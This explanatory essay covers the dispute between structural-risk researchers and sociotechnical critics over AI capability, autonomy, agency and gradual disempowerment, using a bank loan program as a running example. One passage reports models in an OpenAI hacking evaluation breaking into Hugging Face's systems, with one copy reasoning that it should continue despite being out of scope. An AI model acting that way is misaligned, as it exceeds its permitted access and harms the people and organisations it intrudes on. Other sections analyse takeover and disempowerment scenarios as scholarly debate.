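# AI capability and autonomy in the dispute between structural-risk researchers and sociotechnical critics

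## Who disagrees, and what do capability and autonomy mean?

Two groups of researchers who study how artificial intelligence (AI) affects society as a whole seldom agree. Structural-risk researchers worry that people could lose control of economies, governments and culture as machines take over work and judgement, even if no AI system ever turns against anyone. Sociotechnical critics study AI as part of the companies, public agencies and power relations around it, and many of them regard talk of AI "agents" and of an imminent transformation as hype. Both groups write about institutions, incentives and power, but they disagree about how capable AI will become and whether it makes sense to say that an AI system acts at all.

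### Structural risk

Two political scientists, Zwetsloot and Dafoe, gave the idea of structural risk its usual form in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). At the time, most analysts sorted the dangers of AI into accidents, where a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend, and misuse, where someone uses AI unethically, such as to fake a politician's voice. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that this scheme covers only the last step in the causal chain. It implies that the harm would go away if one party behaved differently, for example if an engineer were more careful or a would-be criminal had no access to the tool, but often the harm would still occur.

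Their illustration was the European railway network before the First World War. According to one prominent reading of the war's origins, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped to turn a crisis into a general war. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. Structural risk, in this sense, arises from how AI changes incentives, institutions and the balance of power, rather than from one accident or one malicious user. For example, if AI lets one state track another's missile submarines, the second state may fear losing its power to retaliate. It may then strike early in a crisis, starting a war that might involve no AI system.

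Zwetsloot and Dafoe also described how existing pressures shape AI in turn. After an Uber test car killed a woman in 2018, commentators blamed its vision software. Investigators later found that the car had detected her in time to stop. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that jerky stops would make the car look worse than competitors' cars. At the time, Uber's new chief executive was reportedly considering cutting their unit.

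These cases show that the category exists but give little indication of how large it is. Historians still disagree about the railways, and the article itself describes the submarine scenario as unproven. The article contains no forecast of how capable AI will become.

### The sociotechnical critique

Computer scientists learn early to treat a program as a box with inputs and outputs, and to ignore whatever lies outside it. Researchers on fair machine learning applied this habit to justice by designing models that satisfied a mathematical definition of fairness. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), a group of legal scholars, computer scientists and social scientists, called this an abstraction error. They argued that fairness is a property of social settings such as courts and labour markets, and that a model on its own cannot be fair.

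Their main example is the risk score that many American courts use in deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. The tool's designers may guarantee that it keeps the racial disparity below some limit at given thresholds. But a judge may follow the score, ignore it, or depart from it more readily for some defendants than for others. Suppose the tool recommends release for 60 of every 100 defendants in each of two groups. If judges overrule 5 of those recommendations in one group and 20 in the other, they release 55 people from the first group and 40 from the second. The release rates then differ by 15 percentage points, even though the tool still meets its designers' guarantee.

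Selbst and colleagues named this the Framing Trap and described four others: a tool built for one setting may mislead in another; a formula may not capture what people mean by fairness; a new tool may change the behaviour and values of the people who use it; and the best remedy may involve no technology. The sociotechnical critique generalises from such cases to the view that an AI system can be understood and judged only together with the people, institutions and power relations around it.

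One worry is that "together with everything around it" gives an analyst no place to stop. Selbst and colleagues conceded that including the whole network would defeat the purpose of abstraction, and asked for at least one social element, such as the judge, to be inside the boundary. De Troya, Kernahan and colleagues (2025) go further in *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*. They treat abstraction as something every large organisation needs, and the error as dropping context that matters.

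None of this depends on AI being weak. Even a perfectly accurate risk score would still go to a judge, who would decide how to use it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's argument doesn't require AI to be strong either, and their account of the Uber crash would fit in a paper by Selbst and colleagues. Structural risk and the sociotechnical critique are similar approaches, and the dispute comes from what particular people add to them.

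### Who stands where

Neither group is uniform. Among the critics, the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the sociologist Alex Hanna reject most talk of powerful AI outright. Bender and Gebru wrote the 2021 "stochastic parrots" paper on the dangers of large language models with Margaret Mitchell and others. When an open letter cited the paper in March 2023 in calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems, they refused to support the letter. They replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), that the harms of AI "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". A few months later, Bender and Hanna wrote in Scientific American that the real threat was wrongful arrests, surveillance and deepfake pornography, and that the danger of extinction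 was imagined.

Mitchell, who works at the AI company Hugging Face, signed the 2023 statement but takes the growing autonomy of AI systems seriously. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues argue that risks to people increase as users give up more control. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote the 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", accept that AI may become powerful but expect society to absorb it slowly.

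On the structural-risk side, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could permanently lose influence over society step by step, as AI replaces human labour and judgement. This claim goes much further than any in Zwetsloot and Dafoe, whose examples include nuclear deterrence, monopoly and privacy. A researcher can study structural risk and still think Kulveit and colleagues are wrong.

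The two sides also mostly work separately. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, sorted 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 into safety and ethics by their vocabulary. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field and that only 9.5% of papers mixed the two. These fields are broader than the groups discussed here, since much safety research concerns misbehaving models and barely addresses institutions. Co-authorship patterns also don't show what researchers disagree about.

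### One loan program

Much of the confusion in the dispute comes from a few words that people use for several things at once. The example of a bank's loan program helps separate these meanings. The program reads an application, estimates the chance that the applicant will repay, and recommends whether to approve the loan, with an amount and an interest rate. The bank can have a loan officer review and sign each recommendation before any money moves, or it can send the recommendation to the applicant as its decision, with no officer involved.

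Capability is what an AI system can do when it is given a task. In the bank's case, it is how well the program tells good borrowers from bad. Autonomy is how far an AI system acts without a person directing or checking each step. When the bank removes the officer, autonomy goes up but capability stays the same, because the program hasn't changed. A system can also have high autonomy and almost no capability. For example, a bank could adopt a crude rule that rejects everyone with a missed payment in the past year and leave it running unattended for a decade.

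Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, accordingly treat autonomy as a design decision. They grade it by the user's role, which may be operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The officer who signs is an approver. Capability still matters to that decision, since few banks would knowingly let a bad program handle their money unsupervised. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) argues that an assessment of what an agent can do should inform, but not determine, the autonomy its owners allow.

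*The Value of Man in AI and Man* studies a small-business lender that has moved along this scale in both directions. People made the lending decisions alone from 2016 to 2020, and an AI system made them alone from 2021 to mid-2023. Since then, loan officers have made the final decisions after seeing the system's recommendations. The firm said it brought people back because it wanted to reach clients for whom "soft" information, the kind that does not show up in a data file, may matter more, and because it had to respond to a government cap on interest rates. The first reason is at least partly about capability, since a program cannot weigh information it never receives, but the interest-rate cap is unrelated to the program's capability.

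"With a human check" can also mean quite different things. In a field experiment that the business-school researcher Tian Lu describes in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when the researchers encouraged them to question the AI's recommendations than when they simply accepted them. An officer who approves every recommendation leaves the program nearly as autonomous as it would be without her. *Crediting Humans* (2025), on consumer lending, points out that organisations put a person in the loop both to correct the system and to have someone who carries the liability. The sociotechnical critics plainly have a point here, because an organisation chart doesn't show how autonomous the program really is.

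Agency is harder to define, and the dispute over it is more heated. A program that returns a single score hardly seems to be doing anything. But a bank could install a version that asks the applicant for missing payslips, compares them with tax records, proposes a smaller loan when the figures do not match, and continues until the file is closed. This version would have functional agency, meaning that it pursues a goal over many steps, whatever goes on inside it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) use a similar notion in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. They note that a robot can cross a room and carry out complicated tasks in it without having humanlike beliefs about the room.

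Intentional agency requires more, namely having one's own purposes, understanding and responsibility, as people do. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) argues that AI systems lack it because their purposes come from outside, and that calling them agents draws attention away from the organisations that buy and deploy them. Mitchell and colleagues also doubt that AI agents have it, because these systems are not known to have mental states of the usual sort. They still fear autonomous systems, so a person can reject the idea that AI has intentional agency and still worry about a loan program that runs without a loan officer.

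Not all philosophers side with the critics on this. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, uses a less demanding definition of intentional agency, as goal-directed action based on beliefs and desires, and proposes to test for it by asking whether viewing a system that way explains its behaviour well. The persistent loan program might pass this test, but passing would not make it answerable for a discriminatory refusal, and the rejected applicant would still have to sue the bank.

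### Three kinds of disagreement

Suppose the bank asks a structural-risk researcher and a sociotechnical critic for advice. The researcher expects the program to assess loans better than the best loan officers within three years, even for start-ups with no accounts to show. The critic doubts it, because the program was trained on past borrowers and will keep making mistakes about people who don't resemble them. The researcher says that if the program does improve, the bank will replace its loan officers to avoid losing customers to a rival that answers in seconds. The critic thinks that regulators can require a person's signature, and that a bank worried about discrimination suits will want one anyway. If the critic is wrong about that, the researcher says, the program will be deciding who gets credit. The critic replies that the bank will be deciding, and that people it has already turned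 down want to know why.

The two advisers began with a forecast disagreement, which is about what will happen, above all what AI will be able to do and when. A few years of loan records would settle it. Their exchange about signatures is a causal disagreement, about what would follow from a given level of AI capability. Evidence bears on that too, but it has to come from how banks, regulators and customers behave, not from tests of the program. The last remark opens a framing disagreement, about what words such as "agency" mean, which harms count and which question to ask. The advisers could agree on everything that happened at the same bank over twenty years and still describe it differently.

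LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, argue that terms like "agent" have both a narrow technical sense and a human-like everyday one, so a company can benefit from the everyday sense and fall back on the technical one when somebody objects. If they are right, the choice of word affects who attracts investment and who is held responsible for a refused loan.

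The three kinds of disagreement can also be hard to tell apart, because one may depend on another. The critic may expect officers to keep their jobs only because she expects the program to keep making mistakes. If so, she would drop her causal objection if she saw a program that made none. Or she may think that law and liability would protect the officers however good the program became, in which case a better program wouldn't change her mind. The two positions sound identical to other people. So when a critic dismisses gradual disempowerment as hype, or a structural-risk researcher complains that critics underrate AI, it helps to ask how much the two sides would still disagree if they expected the same technology.

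## What do critics deny when they call AI agency hype?

If a bank renames its loan program an "AI credit agent" and a critic calls the announcement hype, she may mean that the program doesn't understand the applications it reads, or that it won't judge them as well as the bank promised. She may object to the word "agent" because it lets the bank blame software when the bank refuses a loan. Or she may be disputing investors' expectation that such programs will take over most office work within a few years.

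Published criticism of AI contains all four claims, often close together, but a person can accept any one of them and reject the other three. The claims also differ in how much they matter to the gradual disempowerment hypothesis, which fails if AI never becomes good enough to replace people such as loan officers but could come true even if the programs understand nothing.

### The passage about parrots

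The best-known version of the claim about understanding comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). Most of the paper, subtitled "Can Language Models Be Too Big?", is about other concerns, such as the energy that training consumes and enormous collections of web text that overrepresent racist and misogynistic views. The paper defines a language model as a system that learns to predict a piece of text, such as a word, from the text around it. It says that such systems do not understand language and succeed only at tasks "that can be approached by manipulating linguistic form".

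"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", which coined the term in its title, denies that a language model's text is grounded in communicative intent, a model of the world or a model of the reader's state of mind. Its reason is that the training data "never included sharing thoughts with a listener", and that the machine cannot share thoughts anyway. Readers still find meaning in the text because people tend to read intentions into fluent language. The paper concludes that a language model is a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, guided by probabilities about how they combine, "but without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot".

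This argument is about where the text comes from. The word "haphazardly" suggests poor results, but the same reasoning would apply to a model that was always right. The remark about linguistic form does sound like a limit on capability, but how strict a limit depends on which tasks can be approached by manipulating linguistic forms. Computer programs and mathematical proofs are also linguistic forms, and a proof that passes a mechanical check is correct no matter what produced it.

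The reasoning goes back to a thought experiment that Bender and another computational linguist, Alexander Koller, published in 2020. Two people on separate desert islands exchange messages over an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns which messages tend to follow which, and eventually cuts in and impersonates one of the islanders. It handles small talk well, but then the other islander reports that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus has never come across a stick or a bear, so it can't send a useful reply.

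The octopus is exposed when it fails at a task, so the story makes a prediction about capability as well as a point about meaning. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* sorts the uses of "stochastic parrot" into seven distinct arguments and concludes that progress has refuted or badly weakened the ones that predict failure, such as the idea that apparent competence is brittle pattern-matching and will collapse on unfamiliar problems. Another version holds that understanding requires being answerable for what one says. No engineering result could refute that, because answerability is a status that other people grant. A critic who uses the phrase today could mean either, but only the prediction of failure bears on whether the bank can do without its loan officers.

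Eryk Salvaggio (2026), an artist and AI researcher at the University of Cambridge who largely defends the paper, went through the passage line by line in October. He takes the denials to be about what the text is based on, not about everything a company might build around the model. He thinks little changes if a chatbot looks up live data and confirms that a train has left, because the model receives the news as more text. That seems too quick, since a passenger who checks the departures board also learns about the train from text. Salvaggio agrees with the paper about intent, writing that "a dog can go to church, but it cannot be Catholic". He finds the denial about the reader's state of mind harder to defend, because companies use human ratings to fit a model's answers to an imagined reader.

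### Three restatements in 2026

In *Artificial Intelligence*, an encyclopedia article published in January, Bender (2026) keeps the claim about understanding and explains at more length why people resist it. Her main example is ELIZA, a chatbot that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966. It followed simple rules, such as turning "You hate me" into "What makes you think I hate you?" Weizenbaum expected that anyone who saw the rules would realise that nothing in the program understood them. Instead, his secretary asked him to leave the room while she talked to it.

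According to Bender, people interpret a sentence by working out what its author was trying to convey, given what they know about the author and what the author probably knows about them. They can't do this without imagining a mind behind the words, and they do it by reflex even when a machine produced the text. Chatbots strengthen the illusion of a mind by taking turns and saying "I".

All this is a good reason to distrust the feeling of talking to somebody, but it doesn't show that nobody is there, since the feeling would be the same either way. Salvaggio (2026), in *Things I Read About AI in 2026*, points to a more direct attempt to show this by Adrian de Wynter, who built and trained a simple neural network inside the video game *Age of Empires II*. De Wynter noted that any sufficiently powerful medium, including LEGO, could show the same human-like attributes as a language model. Many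 readers will find that absurd and side with Bender, but a philosopher who thinks that minds depend on organisation rather than material could accept it.

Mitchell's restatement is narrower. According to Salvaggio, her essay denies that ChatGPT and Claude were ever stochastic parrots, but *No, "AI" is not a Stochastic Parrot* (Mitchell, 2026) still warns against a faulty inference: language models produce fluent language, people associate fluent language with intelligence, and so people conclude that the models are intelligent. It adds that models train on descriptions of people's thoughts and experiences without taking part in those experiences, so a chatbot can tell you how much it loves camping although it has never gone camping. This point concerns experience rather than capability, since a model that has never camped might still plan a decent camping trip.

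Bender wrote "Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions" in May to answer a series of misreadings. In the passage that Salvaggio quotes, she writes that chatbots "make papier-mâché of their training data", moulded around several balloons. The balloons are the stages of training, the hidden instructions a company places before each conversation, and whatever the user types. The 2021 definition of a stochastic parrot mentioned only the training data and the probabilities.

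The balloons matter because the most common objection to the parrot image is that it describes an early stage in making a language model, not the finished product. The journalist Kelsey Piper argues this in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026). She installed GPT-2, an old model that has had only the first stage of training, and asked it who was president in 1880. The model continued her question as if it were part of a sentence in a history book, and invented a president who resigned under fire. A modern chatbot answers such questions because its developers trained it further, first to follow instructions and then to favour responses that are accurate and satisfy users. Piper attributes almost all of the intelligent behaviour of today's systems to this later training.

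A reader replied beneath the article that every language model still predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) and that later training merely shifts the predictions. Both claims are right about the mechanics, but developers no longer train models only to produce text that resembles existing text. If they reward a model for code that runs, it produces more code that runs, and "haphazardly" becomes a poor description. Nothing in the later training shows that the model means anything by what it writes, though, so critics can still deny that it has communicative intent. *Polly Wants a Better Argument* fairly objects that the original argument makes most sense as a claim about one way of training models on text alone, but people still use it to dismiss the capabilities of all language models. Bender's newer comparison to papier-mâché allows for the later training, but papier-mâché can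 take almost any shape, so a bank can learn very little from the comparison about how well the program will judge loans.

### Do the products work?

The claim that AI products do not work as advertised is about capability, and tests can settle it one product at a time. Bender relies on the computer scientist Deborah Raji and colleagues' survey of documented failures. Some products attempt tasks that no amount of extra data will make possible, such as telling from a photograph of someone's face whether they are a criminal. Others have design errors, or break down in ordinary use because their makers tested them badly. Sellers who exaggerate what a product can do make each of these failures more dangerous. Raji and colleagues also found that most work on AI, including work on its ethics and regulation, assumes that the systems function.

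Critics also dispute claims that AI products are autonomous. Amazon sold its "just walk out" shops as automatic, but workers in India handled the payment system, and one start-up's supposed AI software engineer was actually a group of human engineers, also in India. Bender and Hanna sum this up in their 2025 book *The AI Con* with the phrase "AI is always people". The phrase describes those products accurately, but as a general rule it mixes up two kinds of human work. People who step in during each purchase direct the finished system and so lower its autonomy, while people who label examples before training do not.

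Bender sometimes goes further. The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'* reports that in a November lecture at Harvey Mudd College she said a language model's output is correct "just by chance" and compared the model to a Magic 8 Ball. If she meant that a model is no more likely to be right than a random guess, that is false of any model that does well on a long and difficult exam. She may have meant that nothing in the process aims at truth, so correct answers are a by-product. Even then, a bank can use the model if its answers are reliable enough.

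Bender makes a more careful argument in the January article. She says that claims about the "capabilities" of language models extrapolate from a finite set of test questions, and she considers those claims unsupported without a theory of why the system beats chance. Her warning about extrapolation is sound, and it applies to the loan program, whose makers tested it on past borrowers. But her demand for a theory holds software to a stricter standard than people apply to medicines. Doctors relied on trials and experience to prescribe aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain.

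### Who acted?

Critics who object to the word "agency" are often less concerned with what a program can do than with who is responsible for it. Bender draws on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who described in 1996 how software blurs responsibility: many people contribute to a system, its licence disclaims liability, everyone treats bugs as normal, and the computer is easy to blame. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister announced that a chatbot called Diella would become a cabinet minister and decide public tenders, to prevent corruption. Bender answers that if awarding a tender is purely mechanical, an ordinary program can do it. She thinks it far more likely that the task takes judgement, in which case elected officials are shirking decisions that voters chose them to make.

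Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026) make a similar case in *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone*, written for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American advocacy group. They argue that talk of AI systems learning, thinking and deciding lets large technology companies control the debate over regulation, and that people should describe these systems as products.

An incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 put this argument to a harder test. During an evaluation of hacking skills, the company's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, and headlines announced that AI had gone rogue. Salvaggio (2026), in *Models Don't Go Rogue*, replied that OpenAI had switched off the models' safety mechanisms for the test and left them an indirect connection to the internet. OpenAI had also given the models no way to give up on a task, although 198 of the 898 tasks in the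 set had never been solved by any model. Salvaggio also objects to how reporters count agents, because the "1,200 agents" in OpenAI's account were one model that the company ran 1,200 times, which gives 1,200 chances to catch a mistake or repeat it.

Salvaggio's case against OpenAI is strong, but it doesn't show that agency was absent. In a line he reproduces, one of the running copies wrote that the break-in was outside the intended scope of the task, but that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. Nobody at OpenAI chose that step, which makes it functional agency in the plainest sense. Salvaggio describes the models as less "rogue" than "off leash", but that comparison supports the claim of agency. People hold owners responsible for dogs off the leash because a dog can do things its owner never decided on.

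### Is transformative AI near?

Bender ends her January article by denying that any technology sold as AI is, or soon will be, what its promoters claim. She argues that programs that predict protein shapes, play chess, match faces and translate are separate systems, each built for its own purpose, and that calling them all "artificial intelligence" wrongly suggests a single technology that can learn anything. She also objects when researchers treat a very large dataset, or a wide range of test tasks, as evidence of progress towards a program that learns as flexibly as a person.

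An argument about the word "AI" gives only limited support to a forecast. Even if the word doesn't refer to anything coherent, a particular language model might learn to do most of what a loan officer does. The point about separate systems is also weaker for chatbots, since the same model translates, writes code and answers tax questions.

Other critics look at who profits from the forecasts. Salvaggio accuses AI companies preparing to sell shares of using stories about a product powerful enough to destroy all life to raise their valuations. Duran (2026), in *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*, introduces an interview with Gebru by asking whether the story of a godlike superintelligence is a marketing scheme for seizing natural resources and consolidating power. A chief executive's forecast deserves that suspicion. But the suspicion is a reason to look for better evidence, not evidence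 that the forecast is wrong, and it doesn't apply to forecasters with nothing to sell. Bender and Hanna spent an episode of their podcast, *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, on *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. They treated it as elaborate science fiction.

Critics can also have a low opinion of AI "minds" and still expect AI to change a great deal. Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and Evans argued in Science in 2025 that the debate about large models as intelligent agents rests on a misconception. In their view, the models are a cultural and social technology that lets people use information others have accumulated. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, writing as CRS (2025), groups them with writing and printing in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* and calls them "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval".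 Printing changed European religion and politics even though presses have no intentions. Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, think AI may become very capable but expect the change to be slow.

### Keeping the criticism and dropping the parrot

Salvaggio, for example, has separated these claims in public, which annoyed a fellow critic. *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI* (Salvaggio, 2026), published in February, opens with the sentence "AI technology is advancing." In it, he accepts that agentic systems can write code and keep rewriting it until it works. He calls them "stochastic flocks" because they stack the outputs of many parrots. He argues that criticism of AI has never depended on its being useless, and writes that "systems that don't work would pose no threat to labor".

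His objections grow as the systems improve. People produce software faster than anyone can review it. A household budget calculator that suits the single man who made it may leave a single mother with overdraft fees. When a government uses agents to decide on benefits, errors accumulate unnoticed until a retiree wrongly loses a payment.

The remark about labour is slightly oversimplified, because employers can replace people with a product that works badly. Bender describes translators who lost work after the excitement over ChatGPT and were then offered less money to correct machine translations. But the remark does point to a tension in calling AI both useless and a threat to jobs. Critics who make both claims need to explain why employers would keep paying for the product once they had seen the results.

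A few months later Salvaggio stopped using the parrot image for agentic systems, and he gives his reasons in *On Flocks* (Salvaggio, 2026). He had defended the phrase to a room of AI agent designers in San Francisco, and found that many people stop listening once they hear it. Mitchell's essay had made him doubt that a flock was the right way to extend the metaphor. Bender had criticised his wish to reclaim the name "AI", and he no longer felt he was the right person to defend her work in his own words. These reasons have little to do with whether the image is true, and he says he does not disagree with the original paper.

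Bender suggested in reply that the hostility to the metaphor has something to do with misogyny, and Salvaggio agreed. She also told him that she had at first stopped at "AI technology is advancing", and asked which systems he meant and how he was measuring their advance. He answered that he meant language models that write code, and that the advances were mostly in marketing and the user's experience. His February article seems to concede more, since code that works after several attempts is a result and not only an experience. His newsletter post introducing the article mentions other critics who think even acknowledging the shift to agents feeds the hype.

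Ray and Guest (2026), in *Contra Literacy-Laundering*, fault both critics who use the parrot metaphor to counter hype and critics who revise their criticism whenever the models improve. They care about in what sense the models work and who is harmed. For example, they ask what people lose when they hand over thinking to statistical pattern-matching, and why women do so much of the displaced work. A critic who takes this position can accept nearly any forecast from a structural-risk researcher and still object.

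### Critics who fear autonomy

Some researchers close to this tradition think that a system can act without understanding, and that this is what makes it dangerous. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, by Chan, Salganik and colleagues, was presented in 2023 at the conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, where the parrots paper had appeared two years earlier. It treats agency as a matter of degree and names four characteristics that tend to increase it, none of which requires understanding or a purpose of the system's own. The loan program becomes more agentic if the bank sets it a goal without specifying how to reach it, if its decisions take effect without anyone intervening, if it pursues a measurable target such as repayments, or if its decisions build on one another over a long period.

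Chan and colleagues anticipated the complaint about responsibility, writing that recognising agency in a system does not absolve the people behind it. They said they used the word to draw attention to people's incomplete control over machine-learning systems. Bender and Salvaggio fear that the word has the opposite effect. The disagreement is partly empirical, because researchers could test whether people blame a bank less when its program is described as an agent. Chan and colleagues also discussed collective disempowerment, in which power passes from people in general to automated systems or to the few who build them. A worry much like that of Kulveit and colleagues therefore appeared in the critics' own literature two years before *Gradual Disempowerment*.

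Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, whose 2025 paper opposes fully autonomous agents, grade autonomy by how much the model's output controls what a program does. At the lowest level, the bank's model might write a summary of an application, and nothing else would depend on it. At the next level, its output determines which path the program takes, such as whether an application goes to an officer or straight to approval. Above that, the model chooses which tools to use, such as a search of tax records, and what to enter into them. A multi-step agent, one level higher, also determines what to do next and when to stop. At the top level, the model writes and runs new code. Feng and colleagues' scale, by contrast, grades autonomy by what the user does, so the same multi-step agent could rank higher or lower depending on how closely an officer watches it.

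Mitchell and colleagues' case against full autonomy, the top level of the scale, starts from the fact that language models state falsehoods fluently, a weakness other critics cite as evidence of hype. At the bottom of the scale, a falsehood produces a bad summary, which an officer may notice, but at the top the same error can become a payment or a deleted file before anyone has read the output. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews ran to their stations, and people discovered the mistake by checking one warning system against another. Mitchell and colleagues don't oppose all agents, but they want developers to stop short of full autonomy and keep some control in human hands.

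Bender reaches a similar rule for a different reason. She quotes Weizenbaum's 1976 advice not to give computers "tasks that demand wisdom", since nobody knows how to make them wise. She would keep the loan officer because the program has no judgement, while Mitchell and colleagues would keep her because the program could do harm before anyone stopped it. Kulveit and colleagues could agree with both about what the bank ought to do, but they fear it will dismiss the officer anyway once a capable program costs less and other banks have started to use one.

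## How capable must AI be for gradual disempowerment?

When a bank dismisses its loan officers, humanity as a whole loses very little. Kulveit and colleagues argue, in six claims, that many such decisions in business, government and culture could add up to an irreversible loss of human influence. Some of these claims would be true even without computers, but the conclusion requires machines that can do almost everything people do.

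### The six claims

The argument starts from the claim that the large systems people take part in today, such as economies and governments, mostly give people what they want, although nothing guarantees that they always will. Kulveit and colleagues call this "alignment", but they don't mean that the systems are just. Sociotechnical critics may still object that these systems fail some people, such as a defendant whom a judge has jailed on the basis of a risk score. But the claim only has to establish that people have something to lose, and it assumes nothing about AI.

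Kulveit and colleagues then distinguish two ways people keep these systems responsive to them. They do it deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company, and without trying because the systems can't run without them. A customer can buy coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas wanted the wages, and she has money to spend because someone needs her work too. A government needs taxpayers and clerks, and even a dictator needs police who will carry out his orders. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence matters more than elections do, and that people overlook it because no society has ever lacked it. This claim doesn't involve AI either. The closest thing to a test is the rentier state, which lives on oil revenue rather than taxes and tends to answer less to its citizens. The comparison is suggestive, but Norway grew rich on oil and remained a democracy, so dependence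 on taxpayers can't be the only thing that keeps a government responsive.

AI capability enters the argument with the third claim, that people lose both kinds of influence as economies, cultures and states come to rely less on human work and thought. This requires machines that do the work well and cheaply enough for employers to prefer them. How far reliance falls depends on how many kinds of work the machines take over, because a bank without loan officers still depends on lawyers, cleaners and customers with salaries. The machines also need autonomy. If an officer has to approve each loan, the bank still relies on her judgement, at least on paper. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to stop checking, because AI systems will do too much, too fast, for people to follow, and a company that insists on close oversight will lose business to one that doesn't.

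The required level of capability differs from one field to another. In culture, AI work can compete with better human work by being cheap and personal. Kulveit and colleagues observed in early 2025 that people had taken up AI-generated songs, pictures and stories although the best human artists were often still better. A police state has even less need of all-round ability. If it automates surveillance and crowd control, it no longer depends on officers who might refuse to fire on a crowd, even if its machines could not run a hospital. Such a government would still need taxpayers, but it would have used fairly narrow technology to remove one of the oldest limits on tyranny.

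Economies and governments also reward some things that hurt people, and the fourth claim is that AI will help to pursue these rewards more effectively. Media companies already test variations of a page to find the one that holds people's attention longest. A more capable system could test far more variations, of political slogans as well as videos. It would need little beyond skill at hitting a measurable target and enough autonomy to run the search itself, and a person could still choose the target.

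A piece of culture can spread through AI systems without anyone choosing it. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot occasionally adopted a moody and sometimes hostile character called Sydney. Users shared the conversations, newspapers reported on them, and the reports became training data. Other companies' models could later take on the same character after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, but the character had spread partly because the models reproduced it easily.

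The fifth claim is that trouble in one system spreads to the others. This can happen without AI. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their profits to influence both laws and attitudes to smoking. Kulveit and colleagues add that a remedy in one system can create a weakness in another. If a government taxed AI companies and paid every citizen an income, the payments would make up for lost wages but leave citizens dependent on a government that no longer needed them.

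The last claim, the conclusion, is that if all these systems drift far enough from what people want, people will be unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable to feed themselves. This requires much more of AI than the earlier claims do. As long as an economy depends on some group of workers, or an army on soldiers, they can strike or mutiny. The loss also has to be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that delegation alone doesn't establish this, because people may keep the right to overrule the machines, the means to replace them and institutions that can change the arrangement. For the conclusion to hold, machines must be able to keep power stations, farms and ministries running without people, and people must have lost any realistic way of taking the work back.

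### Wages and spending

The economic part of the argument is the easiest to quantify. Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share of United States gross domestic product (GDP) at about 60% and consumer spending at about 70%. The first figure divides GDP by who receives the income, and the second by who buys the output. Consumers can spend more than workers earn because they also receive dividends, pensions and benefits.

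Suppose a country produces 100 units a year. Workers receive 60, the owners of capital receive 40, and households buy 70. AI then raises output to 1,000 units while total wages stay at 60. Labour's share has fallen from 60% to 6%, although workers as a group are no poorer. If households still spend 70, their share of demand has dropped from 70% to 7%, and most companies no longer make their money by selling to them. The other 930 units might go on data centres, power stations and robots.

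Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. People keep or even increase their wealth but have less and less say in what the economy does. They see a parallel in the Indigenous cultures of North America, which remain marginal in their countries even though their artists have better tools and wider distribution than ever. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is rich. In the example, AI companies might bid up the price of land and electricity until the same 70 units no longer bought enough food and heating.

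The owners who receive the other 940 units are people too, though, and if they spent most of that income on themselves, consumers would still account for most of demand. The economy would build yachts instead of family cars, but still for humans. Kulveit and colleagues accept that share ownership, redistribution or a universal basic income could pass the gains on. Human demand would shrink along with human wages only if owners reinvested almost everything or AI systems decided what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take over more decisions about investment, hiring and suppliers, and mention that some AI systems may in effect own themselves. Labour's share can therefore collapse once machines are capable enough, but AI systems take control from the owners only if they are also autonomous. Until then, the people who own the machines gain the power that workers lose, a danger many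 sociotechnical critics already warn about.

Kulveit and colleagues also describe labour's share as having been "remarkably stable" for over a century, but *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) cites Bureau of Labor Statistics figures showing that it fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019. This fall predates ChatGPT, so labour's share can shift a good deal without modern AI. The same paper estimates that further automation would lower labour's share but raise average wages. In the model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), labour's share shrinks whenever employers can substitute AI for workers fairly easily (an elasticity of substitution above 1), but wages keep rising until substitution passes a second, higher threshold. Relative disempowerment could therefore begin long before machines can do everything.

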